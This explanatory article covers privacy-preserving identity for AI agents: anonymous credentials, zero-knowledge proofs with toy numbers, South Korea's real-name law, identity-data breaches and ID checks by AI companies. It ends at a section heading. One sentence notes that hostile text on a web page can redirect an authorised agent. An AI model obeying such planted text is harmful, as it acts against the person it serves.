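# Privacy-preserving identity for AI agents: accountability without exposing dissidents and journalists

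## How to prove something without giving a name

Privacy-preserving identity is the study of how people can prove things about themselves online, such as that they are adults, have paid or have not been banned, without disclosing who they are. Its central ideas come from cryptography in the 1980s, when computerised payments and records made it easy to compile a file on everybody. The subject now has a new use in AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that take actions, such as browsing or paying, on someone's behalf. Websites, AI companies and governments increasingly want to know whom an agent is acting for, and the simplest way to find out is to ask for a name.

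Giving a name is dangerous for some people. Suppose a journalist has fled a country whose government imprisons reporters. She still reports on the country from abroad, and her parents still live there. Her AI agent collects court filings and company records from a commercial archive. One day the archive blocks the agent and asks its owner to prove her identity with a passport scan.

The journalist is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation who the agent acts for and who answers for it. The archive is running a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Under a KYC duty or policy, a provider verifies a customer's legal identity and usually keeps a record. If she complies, the archive will hold a file that ties her legal name to every document her agent fetched.

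She might instead offer a credential, which is a statement about its holder that an issuer has signed and that the holder can show to others. Her press union could be the issuer, and the archive would be the verifier, the party that checks the credential. An ordinary press card is also a credential, but it shows her name and photograph. The problem is how little of a credential a verifier can see and still have good reason to believe it.

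The archive has reasons to want agents identified. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online log-in, describes two problems. Some agents act so much like their users that a service cannot tell the two apart, and open registration schemes create software clients with no link to any accountable party. Both problems make abuse easy and redress hard. The paper's remedy is an access token that names the user and the agent separately. The paper also acknowledges that the traceability auditors need lets others follow a user across services and build a profile. It describes a possible two-tiered web that admits identified agents and restricts anonymous ones.

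### Four demands in one question

"Who is behind this agent?" can mean at least four things. With a passport scan, an agent's operator answers all four at once, which is convenient for whoever keeps the records but puts journalists at risk.

The archive may only want to know whether the agent has an accountable owner. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) observes that an AI agent has no legal personhood and that its standing comes from a human or an organisation. If the agent knocks out a server or defrauds another customer, the victim needs somebody to answer for it. A deposit, or a sponsor who accepts liability, might satisfy the archive without revealing the journalist's name when she arrives.

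The archive may instead need to check an attribute of the agent's owner, such as whether she is over 18, a subscriber, or an accredited reporter. Millions of people can share one attribute, and the archive does not need to know which of them she is.

A site may also want to know whether it faces one actor or many. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many to escape limits or outvote others, and agents make this easy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone holding an agent's container image or access key can copy it indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. A site that allows 100 downloads a day per visitor needs to recognise repeat visitors but doesn't need to know who they are.

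The archive needs her legal name only if it has to identify her as a court or a bank would. Some victims do need the person's legal name, since they can't sue a pseudonym for damages. But a site that collects passports just to cap downloads holds a much more dangerous record than it needs.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

The tools for answering the narrower questions build on one another, and the simplest is the hash. A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards or to find two inputs with the same output. But hashing personal data doesn't keep it secret when there are few enough possible values to try them all. People now alive have only about 40,000 possible birth dates, so a laptop can hash every one in a moment and look for a match.

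The solution is to hash the birth date together with a long random number, called a salt. This produces a commitment, a value that hides a piece of data but lets the holder reveal it later and prove that it hasn't changed. Anyone trying to guess the date would also have to guess the salt. The holder cannot later claim a different date, because she would need to find another date and salt with the same hash.

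A digital signature lets an issuer vouch for data. The issuer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that this issuer signed exactly this message.

Combining commitments and signatures already gives a crude form of privacy. Slamanig (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, describes how an early design for the European Union's digital identity wallet used them. The issuer signs a list of salted hashes, one for each attribute, and the holder reveals only the attributes she chooses. Our journalist could prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name.

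However, she shows the same signature and the same list of hashes every time, and they identify her about as well as a serial number would. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) considers the obvious fix, which is to give her many signatures and have her use each one once. The credential then grows with the number of uses she wants. Worse, the issuer made each signature and can remember who received it, so it can still trace her uses back to her by comparing records with the verifiers.

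In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) describes a way to prove something without giving a name, called the blind signature, and explains it with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a slip of paper inside, the bank stamps the outside, and the carbon transfers the stamp to the slip. When the slip comes back from a shop, the bank recognises its stamp but cannot tell which of the many envelopes it stamped held the slip.

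Arithmetic can replace the envelope, as an example with small numbers shows. The bank calculates modulo 33, which means it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. Its public exponent is 3 and its private exponent is 7. A customer who wants a signature on the number 5 picks a random blinding number, 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the bank. The bank signs it by raising it to the private exponent, and 7⁷ leaves 28. The customer divides 28 by her blinding number to get 14. This is a valid signature on 5 because raising 14 to the public exponent, 14³, leaves 5.

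The bank has seen 7 and 28, but not 5 or 14. For any other number she might have blinded (except multiples of 3 or 11), exactly one blinding number would have produced the same 7. The bank therefore can't work out which number she used, however much computing power it has, and Chaum calls this untraceability unconditional. The protection against forgery is of a weaker kind, because it depends on a calculation that is only thought to be infeasible.

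### A zero-knowledge proof modulo 23

A blindly signed slip is good for only one use, because it looks the same every time it is shown. To use one credential repeatedly, the holder has to convince each verifier that she has a valid signature without revealing it. She can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

In the classic small example, from Schnorr's *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards*, the prover shows that she knows a secret exponent. This is still the simplest case in *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a draft specification for the Internet Research Task Force.

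All arithmetic is modulo 23, and the base is g = 2. The powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then they repeat. The cycle has 11 steps, so the base has order 11 and exponents work modulo 11. The journalist's secret is x = 7, and her public value is y = 2⁷ = 13.

1. She picks a random one-time number, the nonce, say 4. She sends t = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say c = 3.
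3. She computes s = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11, and sends s = 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ equals t × yᶜ. On the left, 2³ = 8. On the right, 13³ leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8.

The two sides agree because both are 2 raised to the power "nonce plus challenge times secret". The check has the same multiplicative form in the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Schnorr's Protocol*. (Orrù and Yun write the group with plus signs, which changes the look and nothing else.)

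This proof is convincing because anyone who can answer two challenges for the same t can calculate the secret x, and so knows it. If, after sending t = 16, she could also answer a challenge of 5, the right answer would be 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. The two answers differ by 6 − 3 = 3 and the challenges by 5 − 3 = 2, and 3 divided by 2, modulo 11, is 7, which is the secret. An impostor can prepare for one challenge at most, and so gets through one time in eleven. With the group sizes that Orrù and Yun specify, the odds are below one in 2²⁵⁰.

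The same subtraction is also a warning to programmers. Software that uses a nonce twice hands over the secret.

The verifier learns nothing about x, because someone who doesn't know that x is 7 can produce an equally convincing transcript. The faker chooses the challenge and the answer first, say c = 5 and s = 8, and then works out which t would make the check succeed. Modulo 23, 2⁸ is 3 and 13⁵ is 4, so t has to be 3 divided by 4, which is 18 (18 × 4 = 72, which leaves 3). The transcript 18, 5, 8 passes. Fakes of this kind have exactly the same statistical distribution as real conversations, so a real conversation cannot contain any information about x that the faker lacked. The verifier was convinced because t arrived before anyone had chosen the challenge, but a recording doesn't show that order. If the archive saved the exchange and showed it to the journalist's old government, it would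 prove nothing to them.

The argument depends on the verifier picking challenges at random, as the rules require. Most real systems also remove the exchange between prover and verifier. The prover computes the challenge herself by hashing the statement together with t, so she cannot choose the challenge before t. Anybody can check such a proof at any time, and the deniability is lost.

The toy numbers provide no security, since eleven guesses are enough to find the secret. Real groups have orders of about 78 digits, but a large enough quantum computer could break even those, so Orrù and Yun advise against using these proofs where the adversary may have one. Such a computer could calculate x from the public value that accompanies the proof, though the proof itself would still leak nothing.

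### Anonymous credentials, nullifiers and the crowd

Schnorr's proof is zero-knowledge, but it doesn't make the journalist anonymous by itself, because she shows the same public value, 13, on every visit. She instead needs to prove that she knows a secret this issuer has signed, without revealing which secret. An anonymous credential allows this. Its holder can prove that she has it, or prove facts in it, without letting the verifier recognise her.

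Chaum proposed a scheme in which a person uses a different, randomly chosen pseudonym with each organisation. She can get a credential from one organisation under one pseudonym and show it to a second organisation under another, and each organisation sees only the pseudonym she uses with it. Early practical schemes required a new signature from the issuer for every unlinkable use. In 2001, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* introduced the first practical scheme in which a user can show a credential as often as she likes, without involving the issuer or making the uses linkable.

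*A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols* generalises their system and shows how the pieces from the previous pages fit together. The user commits to her secret, and the issuer signs the committed value without learning it. Later, the user proves in zero knowledge that she knows a signature on the hidden value. She draws fresh random numbers for every proof, so nothing recurs from one visit to the next. The hidden values can include a birth date or a country, and she can prove statements about them, such as "born before this day in 2008", without revealing them.

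Anonymity this strong creates two problems for the verifier. The first is that a user could lend her credential to all her friends. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya deter this by tying a user's credentials together, so that anyone who lends one of them for a single use gives away all of them. Others bind the credential to a chip, though Slamanig notes that people can lend devices too.

The other problem is the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many, because a verifier who cannot recognise users cannot tell how many there are. The usual answer is a nullifier, a value derived from the user's secret, which reveals repeated use in one context without naming the user. Chaum's bank used a forerunner of this when it kept a list of spent note numbers. For a reusable credential, the holder computes the nullifier from her secret and a label for the context, and proves that this secret is the one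 in her credential.

In the toy group, suppose the archive's label corresponds to the base 18 and a discussion forum's label to the base 9. With the secret 7, the journalist's nullifier at the archive is 18⁷, which leaves 6, on every visit, so the archive can count her visits. At the forum it is 9⁷, which leaves 4. In a group of proper size, the two sites cannot tell that the two nullifiers belong to one person. Orrù and Yun warn that the proof itself cannot serve as the nullifier, because its random numbers make it different each time.

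The label determines which of a person's visits a site can link. If the label is the site's name, the nullifier acts as a pairwise pseudonym, an identifier that stays the same with one party but differs with every other. If the label also contains the date, the nullifier changes each day, so the site can't use it to link her visits from different days. This is enough for tokens that cap a visitor's daily requests.

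A nullifier detects when somebody uses the same credential twice, but not when one person has obtained two credentials. To prevent that, Chaum proposed an "is-a-person" organisation that would check thumbprints and give everyone at most one signature. He thought the thumbprint file would be fairly harmless, because blind signing would keep the organisation from linking a print to anything else. He may be right, but the organisation would still hold everybody's thumbprints, and the guarantee of one credential per person would be only as reliable as the organisation itself.

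One way cryptographers measure how well these tools hide somebody is unlinkability, which means that two uses of a credential cannot be tied to each other or to its issuance. Slamanig distinguishes three strengths of it. In the first, different verifiers cannot link a user's visits. In the second, the issuer cannot learn where she goes. In the third, both remain true even when the issuer and the verifiers pool everything they know. Slamanig considers the third the most realistic test, and the single-use signatures fail it.

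The anonymity set is all the people or agents who could have produced a given proof. A proof of "over 18" hides a journalist among all the adults who hold the credential, but a proof of "exiled reporter, member of this union, resident in this city" might hide her among a dozen, even though the cryptography is just as sound. Sometimes the issuer's name alone reveals too much. Slamanig describes credentials that hide it, so the verifier learns only that the issuer is on a list it accepts.

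### Four adversaries

Whether any of this protects the journalist depends on who is looking for her, and four adversaries cover most of the ground.

An honest-but-curious website follows the protocol but stores whatever it receives and compares its records with those of other sites. Passport checks give such sites a perfect shared identifier for linking a person's records. Pairwise pseudonyms, which differ from site to site, and unlinkable proofs remove that identifier.

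Once someone copies a provider's database, the provider's good intentions and privacy policy can't protect its users. Their exposure depends on what the provider stored. If the database holds a nullifier and a proof of age, the thief gets those, along with whatever was in the server logs.

An issuer may collude with verifiers by giving them its records. In theory, blind signatures and multi-use anonymous credentials protect users even then, because nothing in those records matches what the verifiers see. But Slamanig warns that when people fetch a credential just before using it, the issuer and the verifier can compare timestamps and narrow the anonymity set to those who were online in the same few minutes.

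A hostile state is the hardest adversary to defend against, because it can recruit the others. It can order companies within its reach to hand over data or change their software, watch networks, and question the parents. If it seizes the journalist's phone, it can use the secret that protected her to trace her. From x = 7, an investigator can compute that she was number 6 at the archive and number 4 at the forum, then find her past activity in both sites' records. The state may also be the issuer. If people derive their credentials from its passports, it can refuse a critic a passport or withdraw one already issued.

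Victims of abuse also need an adversary model, one in which the anonymous user is the suspect. Chaum proposed that organisations regularly certify "no serious abuse", and that anyone who could not produce the certificate would lose access everywhere. This stops repeat offenders but doesn't compensate their victims, and Chaum conceded that a transaction system can do little more than prevent further transactions. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya went further and let a user agree that a designated party may reveal her identity under stated conditions. This is a form of identity escrow, and the same mechanism that helps a defrauded customer identify her also helps a hostile state do so.

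### What the proof leaves out

A proof about a credential shows that the issuer signed something, but no mathematical proof can show that the issuer told the truth. A bribed clerk can certify a child as an adult, and an intelligence service with its own passport office can certify any number of non-existent people.

Otsuka and colleagues note that an "agent card", the file in which an operator describes an agent's abilities and owner, is self-declared. They add that even perfect authentication does not establish what an agent will do next, since hostile text on a web page can redirect a properly authorised agent a moment later. The archive could verify the journalist's credential correctly and still receive many requests she never intended.

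On the journalist's side, most leaks come from what happens around the proof, such as checking whether an issuer has revoked her credential. EU law requires wallet technology to enable unlinkability where a service does not need to identify the user, but *ShadowPath* (2026) points out that services can still link her visits if each status check exposes the same position in the same revocation list. Her network address can also leak. Slamanig leaves this out of the analysis and assumes that something like Tor, a network that relays traffic to hide its origin, works ideally, while stressing that it has many problems in practice. If the journalist's agent connects directly from her flat, the archive receives her network address along with her anonymous proof.

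A payment can identify a user even if she has proved what she needs to without giving her name. Chaum warned in 1985 that payments from one account let organisations link their records on a person. A card number does the same today when she pays for an archive subscription or for an account with the AI company that runs her agent. That company may also see her instructions in full.

An agent's behaviour can also narrow down who is using it. If it fetches every new filing about the same three ministers an hour after each court session, it could be working for only a few people. That number shrinks further if its user publishes the results in a recognisable prose style.

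## South Korea's real-name law and the harm done by stored identities

The archive chose to require a passport scan, but South Korean law imposed a similar rule on the country's largest websites from July 2007 until August 2012. People had to prove who they were before they could post. The law is the most fully documented test of compulsory identification online.

The law responded to a real problem with online abuse. In 2005 a passenger on a South Korean subway photographed a young woman who had refused to clean up after her dog, and posted the pictures online. Cho and Kim recount in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* that within days strangers had exposed her identity and her past and were asking about her relatives. Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that a run of celebrity suicides, which many people blamed on malicious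 comments, added to the pressure for the law.

### What the law required

According to a judgment by the Constitutional Court of Korea (2012), the law at first covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 users a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), could order a site to comply and fine it up to 30 million won if it refused.

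Users could still post under a nickname, as long as the site could find out whose it was. In effect this was identity escrow, with the website holding each user's real name.

The law let sites check people by official digital certificate, by fax or in person, but these methods were impractical, so sites mostly relied on credit-rating agencies. The agencies matched a name against a phone number, a credit card or a resident registration number, which the state gives to citizens. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't post. A site had to keep the verification record for as long as the post stayed up and for six months afterward, so it might never be allowed to delete the record if nobody deleted the post.

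### Did people behave better?

The law probably reduced swearing a little on some forums. Cho and Kim have the most useful numbers. They counted the posts on two political forums that contained any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and the 60 days after the law took effect. Users of the first forum, on a big portal, wrote under nicknames. The second forum belonged to a newspaper and already displayed real names. For comparison, Cho and Kim made the same counts for the same part of 2006, when there was no law.

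| Share of posts with swear words | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 (law begins) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 (law begins) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by about one and a half percentage points when the law took effect, whereas it had risen the year before. Over six months it fell further, to 3.26%. Users of the real-name forum were already identifiable, and swearing there hardly changed, as would be expected if the law worked by making people identifiable.

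There are reasons to be careful with this result. The bottom row of the table shows a fall of 1.7 points in a year without the law, which is bigger than the fall attributed to the law. Cho and Kim also followed individual users. Of the 199 people who swore on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after it. The figure for 2006 was 30%. So the forum may have become politer because different people were posting, rather than because individual users changed their behavior. Most large Korean sites had also been checking identities at sign-up before 2007, so existing members had nothing new to do when the law took effect, and the main change for them was the publicity.

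Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system*, found that on another portal, slander and swearing declined only in replies to abusive posts, not in the posts that started a discussion. If that is right, the law reduced retaliation but did not stop people from starting quarrels. Cho and Kim point out that this study covered only ten days on either side of the law. The KCC's own figures, from a report quoted by Global Voices, show that malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and that the share fell by just 0.9 points the next year.

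The effect on participation is less clear. Average daily posts on Cho and Kim's nickname forum dropped from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, although the number of people posting barely changed. Six months later there was more posting than before the law, but a presidential election took place in those months, and Cho and Kim think political events drove the traffic. Woo and colleagues found fewer posts, replies and distinct network addresses. None of these counts identify who stopped posting, so a forum's totals could rise because partisans joined even if a civil servant with inside knowledge left.

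Five years later, as the law neared its end, some news sites had stopped verifying identities and others had not. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) compared 13,219 comments on 26 sites during the April 2012 election campaign. On the sites that still verified identities, 18.1% of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5% on the others. This doesn't establish that identity checks make people ruder, because only five sites still verified and they may have had angrier readers. The gap remained after Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much each person wrote, but that adjustment doesn't account for the politics of a newspaper's audience.

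Their other comparison may matter more. Of the comments posted through a social-media account, which let readers click through to the commenter's profile, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% of the rest. Commenters chose which account to use, so this too is only a correlation, but it suggests that people care more about what their peers can see than about what the police could find out. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, studied a website that began showing each user's past comments. Malicious comments fell, but so did all other kinds. A site can show these histories without knowing anyone's legal name, since a stable pseudonym is enough to link a user's comments.

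The evidence for identification is better where money is involved. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two Chinese investment platforms that introduced real-name checks at different times, and found that the information users posted improved on the platform that had adopted the checks, relative to the other. Bad stock tips are closer to fraud than swearing is, so this finding supports the case for identification among people who worry about being cheated. It has little bearing on political speech, where people can be arrested for accurate posts.

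### The theft of 35 million records

In July 2011 hackers stole the records of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both run by SK Communications. Yoon (2011) reported that the KCC called it the biggest data breach in South Korea's history. According to the Associated Press' *SKorea* (2011), the thieves took names, phone numbers and email addresses, along with registration numbers and passwords that the company said it had encrypted.

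The case for blaming the real-name law, as critics did, is weaker than it looks. Large sites had collected registration numbers before the law required any check, and the KCC didn't apply the law to social networks, which it regarded as private spaces. The law did, however, stop the sites it covered from discarding verification records. By that December the KCC had accepted part of the criticism. It announced that it would phase out the collection of registration numbers online and review the verification system, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to overhaul controversial online identification law* (2011).

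### Why the Constitutional Court struck the law down

Media Today, an online news company, challenged the law, as did three people who had tried to post anonymously on YouTube's Korean site and two news sites. The KCC replied that the law didn't require anyone to publish a real name and affected only people who chose to post in public. On 23 August 2012 the Court ruled unanimously against the KCC.

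The judges accepted that the law had a legitimate aim and that identifying people was a suitable way to pursue it. They also rejected the claim that the law amounted to censorship, because it didn't depend on what a post said. But they objected that the state had less intrusive ways to get the same result. Investigators could trace an offender afterwards through a network address, sites could delete or temporarily block a post, and courts could award damages. The judges granted that an offender using somebody else's computer might escape tracing, but an offender could also defeat the identity check by using somebody else's name and registration number.

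The Court then weighed the law's meagre benefits against its harms. The KCC's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts, and users were moving to foreign sites that didn't check their identities. Google, for example, disabled YouTube uploads and comments for Korea rather than comply, but users got round this by changing their country setting, and the KCC eventually exempted the site. The Court was concerned that people who weren't sure what was illegal would say nothing, and that stored records might leak or investigators might use them for other purposes. It thought anonymity was especially valuable to people without power, who can use it to criticise the majority and the state.

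Some identification rules in South Korea outlasted the ruling. On the same day, the Court dismissed a challenge to the provision under which portals handed user data to investigators, according to a statement by the Korean campaign group PSPD, *Welcoming the Constitutional Court's Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012). A separate real-name rule for election periods remained until the Court struck it down in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). Choi, in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*, reports that the Court later upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions.

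### How a legal demand reaches a journalist

The Court's preferred alternative, tracing a network address after the event, is less intrusive than checking everyone's identity in advance, but the Chinese state used the same method to catch Shi Tao.

Shi was a journalist at a business newspaper in Changsha. In April 2004 he used a Yahoo email account to send a website in New York his notes on an official instruction to the Chinese press about the approaching fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Police detained him that November. In April 2005 a Changsha court convicted him of illegally providing state secrets to foreign entities and sentenced him to ten years in prison, of which he served more than eight.

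The court's judgment lists account information from Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary among the evidence. Yahoo's records included the network address somebody used the account from at a particular minute on the night of 20 April, and that address led to the newspaper's office. Yahoo said it had to obey Chinese law, and in 2007 it settled a lawsuit that Shi and others brought in the United States.

Yahoo's log entry was enough to expose Shi, without a copy of his identity card, once a telephone company could identify whose line it was. A service that doesn't check names can therefore still hold the information a persecutor needs. A verified name makes the search easier because nobody has to match a line to a person, and it identifies users even if they have hidden their network address. China has since added a national online identity service, so such a search would now have a quite different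 starting point.

Yahoo exposed Shi by answering a demand that was valid where it did business, not through a technical failure. Encrypting the database wouldn't have helped him, since Yahoo could read its own records. A company can be made to hand over any records it has, so the only way to prevent this is not to keep them.

### How theft reaches everybody else

Thieves can take stored identity documents without a court order, and they may have no interest in politics. In autumn 2025 Discord, a chat service on which people mostly use nicknames, announced that photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents may have been exposed (*Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service*, 2025). Discord said the exposure came from 5CA, a customer support contractor that had used the documents to review appeals about users' ages.

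Discord did not explain in its statement why the images had been kept. The same support records could include a person's name, username, email address and network address, so for some users the leak would have linked a username to a face and a legal name. Who was at fault is still disputed. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that 5CA denied its systems had been compromised and that the attackers claimed to hold 2.1 million identity documents. Discord called such figures false and part of an extortion attempt.

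A far larger breach occurred in 2026 at IDScan, which checks identity documents for customers including car-rental firms, entertainment venues and cannabis shops. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, explains that staff scan a visitor's licence at the door and that IDScan stores the scan in its cloud to help verify later ones. According to the company's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), intruders had access from 4 April to 2 September.

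IDScan's preliminary estimate was that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people. The criminals selling the data advertised scans of more than 153 million driving licences. They also had some 10 million identity cards and at least 579,000 medical cards, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026). IDScan has not explained how it reached its much lower number. The data was real; the journalist Brian Krebs, who broke the story, found his own licence in it.

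Many of these people had gone to a bar or rented a car but had never opened an account with IDScan. The stolen scans link names and home addresses to photographs, so someone with a picture of an unknown protester could search the scans for the same face. In November six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other identity companies, asking about their security and how long they keep data. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that one of their worries was that foreign adversaries can infer what Americans do from commercial data tied to government documents. Krebs (2026) adds in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that many makers of ID-scanning kiosks publish nothing about how long they keep images and often let the buyer decide.

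### The case for anonymity, and the people it leaves without a defendant

In a 2015 report to the Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, argued that people need some privacy to form opinions, and that in hostile countries encryption and anonymity may be all that provides it. International law lets states restrict expression only through a clear law, for one of a few legitimate aims, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A blanket ban on anonymity fails this test because it restricts everyone, regardless of what they have done. Kaye therefore urged states not to require SIM card registration or make identification a condition of using online services.

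Kaye accepted that criminals use these tools too, and would allow courts to order decryption in individual cases, under a warrant. But he opposed key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of everyone's decryption keys, because everyone's safety then depends on that party. The same worry applies to a website that holds everyone's names. But his argument is mainly about what states may do, so it has less force against a private archive that requires a passport to prevent scraping.

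Victims can fairly object that a right to anonymity leaves some people unable to sue. The Korea Times (2012) predicted that abuse would surge after the ruling and cited a government agency's survey in which more than half of the respondents had been victims of malicious or false posts. When Korean legislators later proposed making sites display commenters' IDs, Asia Economy's *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?* reported support from people who had been targets of malicious comments, including a 25-year-old student.

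The Court's alternatives serve some victims better than others. Deleting a post helps a person who has been defamed, but not someone trying to recover lost savings. In many countries a victim can ask a court to order a website to disclose the information it holds about a user, but the order is useless if the website holds none. Names collected in advance would help here if they were genuine. A careless abuser will probably give their real name, but a professional fraudster will give someone else's.

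### From commenters to agents

The Korean studies counted swear words that people typed themselves, often in anger. If identification made those people more careful, it did so as they typed. An AI agent's owner may be asleep when it floods a server or fills in a fraudulent form, and so can't be more careful at that moment. Owners who know that victims could find them might still test their agents properly and set spending limits, but neither the forum studies nor the Chinese one measured this.

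Victims may also have more at stake with AI agents than with online comments. An insulting comment rarely costs anyone money, but an agent that can make payments and open accounts can quickly do expensive damage. This strengthens the case for requiring an accountable owner, but not for having every website store passport records.

The evidence about breaches applies more directly to agents, because a stolen database is just as dangerous whether a person or a program prompted the identity check. Breaches also make the checks less reliable. A scanned licence used to be decent evidence that the sender was the person in the photograph. Now that millions of scans have been stolen, somebody who wants to run a thousand agents under a thousand names can try to buy the identities, while the exiled journalist would still be sending her own.

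## Identity checks for access to AI models and computing power

Like the archive, the company that hosts the AI model behind the journalist's agent might ask for her passport, and it can stop the agent working everywhere at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can now ask some customers for an identity document or a picture of their face. OpenAI started in April 2025 with organisations that wanted its advanced models (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Anthropic followed in April 2026.

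### What the companies ask for

The companies explain their rules on help pages, mainly OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* and Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of certain products, features, models or programmes | Use of "certain capabilities", routine integrity checks, safety and compliance | Use of features prone to abuse |
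| Verification firm | Persona, according to a user on OpenAI's forum | Persona | No outside firm named |
| Evidence | Physical photo ID from a supported country, sometimes a selfie | Physical photo ID from "most countries", sometimes a live selfie | Varies: text message, phone check, selfie video, ID, or another user's word |
| How long the company keeps it | No period given | No period given | Until the user deletes it, or longer after a violation |
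| After a failure | No manual override; retry or appeal only where offered | Several attempts, then a help form; a separate form to appeal a ban | 30-day wait after two failed selfie videos |

A customer can't tell from these triggers how to avoid a check. Anthropic's privacy policy refers only to "certain circumstances". According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the verification section took effect in July 2026 and covers consumer accounts but not business ones. When reporters asked for details, a spokesman pointed them to a post by a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, who described the change as an appeals process for a "small subset" of flagged accounts. TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) reports that the spokesman wouldn't say how many people that was. The triggers on Anthropic's help page are much broader than Shihipar's description.

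Google's general instructions don't mention its Gemini models, but its billing system can run a separate identity check. In the Google developer forum post *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, Prepmind_AI asked why every request was failing on launch day. According to the reply, customers can't spend prepaid credits while an identity check on their billing account is pending.

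The records listed in Anthropic's policy are the image of the identity document, the information on it, a photo or video of the customer, a template of the face's geometry and the result of the check, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic staff can view them when needed, such as for an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but its spokesman did not immediately tell TechCrunch how long that is. Roblox, another Persona customer, says users' images are deleted immediately after processing. Keeping the images off Anthropic's systems protects them if Anthropic is hacked, but a thief could still steal them by breaking into Persona, and a court could demand them from either company.

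Google gives users more control by letting them delete an ID or selfie video themselves, though it may keep the file for a while if they have broken a rule. Within two years, it automatically deletes the documents that YouTube creators submit.

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse digital identity documents, including mobile driving licences. They also refuse scans and screenshots, so they presumably want to stop people submitting copies. But some digital documents, unlike plastic cards, let a customer prove her age or country of residence without revealing her name, and she can't use that option with either company.

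### Russian passports and expired ones

In October 2026, some Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. One of them published a letter in which Anthropic cited "a large number of signals" that he had violated its usage policy but did not name a violation. Another user appealed without success.

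These reports come from the users themselves, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) stresses that nobody has independently verified that nationality alone caused the bans. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them. Some Chinese passport holders kept their access, while others passed a check and lost access later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Meduza does not describe any of the banned users as a dissident, but an exiled dissident would have to upload the same kind of passport.

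Anthropic's published rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country, companies registered or controlled there, and those companies' employees wherever they live, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains. The rules don't mention citizenship. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the limits on ownership by pointing out that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A reporter who has fled such a government is unlikely to cooperate with it, even though it issued her passport.

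OpenAI's rules could also exclude exiles. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries, which in 2025 meant those where it offered its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. Belarus is not on OpenAI's list of those countries. Since 2023 Belarusian consulates have refused to renew the passports of citizens abroad, so an exile may have only an expired Belarusian passport, which OpenAI rejects both because it has expired and because of the country that issued it. OpenAI accepts residence permits, which should help a Belarusian who has settled in Poland, but someone still waiting for an asylum decision may have no document that it accepts.

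In the OpenAI forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder wherever they lived. The thread also included a complaint that Persona says very little about which countries' documents it supports.

### The dispute over Persona

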